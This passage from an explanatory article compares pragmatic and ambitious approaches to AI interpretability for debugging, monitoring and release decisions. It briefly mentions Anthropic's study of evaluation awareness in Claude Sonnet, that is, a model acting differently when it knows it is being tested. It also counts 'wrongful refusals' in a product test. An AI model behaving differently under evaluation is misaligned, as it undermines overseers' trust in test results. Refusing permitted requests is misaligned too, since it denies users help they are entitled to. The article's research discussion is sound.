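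The final product doesn't use the feature. When the supplier updates the model, the team reruns all 400 requests and finds 7 wrong promises and 5 wrongful refusals, which is within its limits.

### Pragmatic or ambitious interpretability

The refund team judged its finding by whether it improved the product. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for a similar standard in research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal.

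*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only after these have failed. It also allows curiosity-driven work, but with a time limit and a proxy task to validate the result. It cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

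Critics think this standard selects the wrong research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that looking inside the model takes extra work, yet interpretability has to compete with methods that skip it, so research continues only if it beats the baseline, even if it explains little. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. Cammarata's proposal to map a whole network is a concrete version of the ambitious programme.

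The case for ambitious interpretability is strongest in release decisions, because a full account of a model's mechanisms might show how it will behave on inputs unlike the proxy task it was tested on, which success on that task can't show. But nobody has such an account of a large language model, and more than one explanation may fit the same computation. Nanda's hopes have become more modest. According to the summary of his July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, the aim is to pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and use other techniques to fill the gaps.

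For a team with limited time, the pragmatic approach means setting a deadline, trying the baselines first and dropping any method based on the model's internals that doesn't beat them. The ambitious approach means studying one small model for months without expecting a better product. A product team should take the pragmatic approach to debugging, monitoring and changing behaviour. Neither approach can yet show that a model is safe to release, so release decisions still have to rely mainly on behavioural tests, safeguards and limits on what the model can do.
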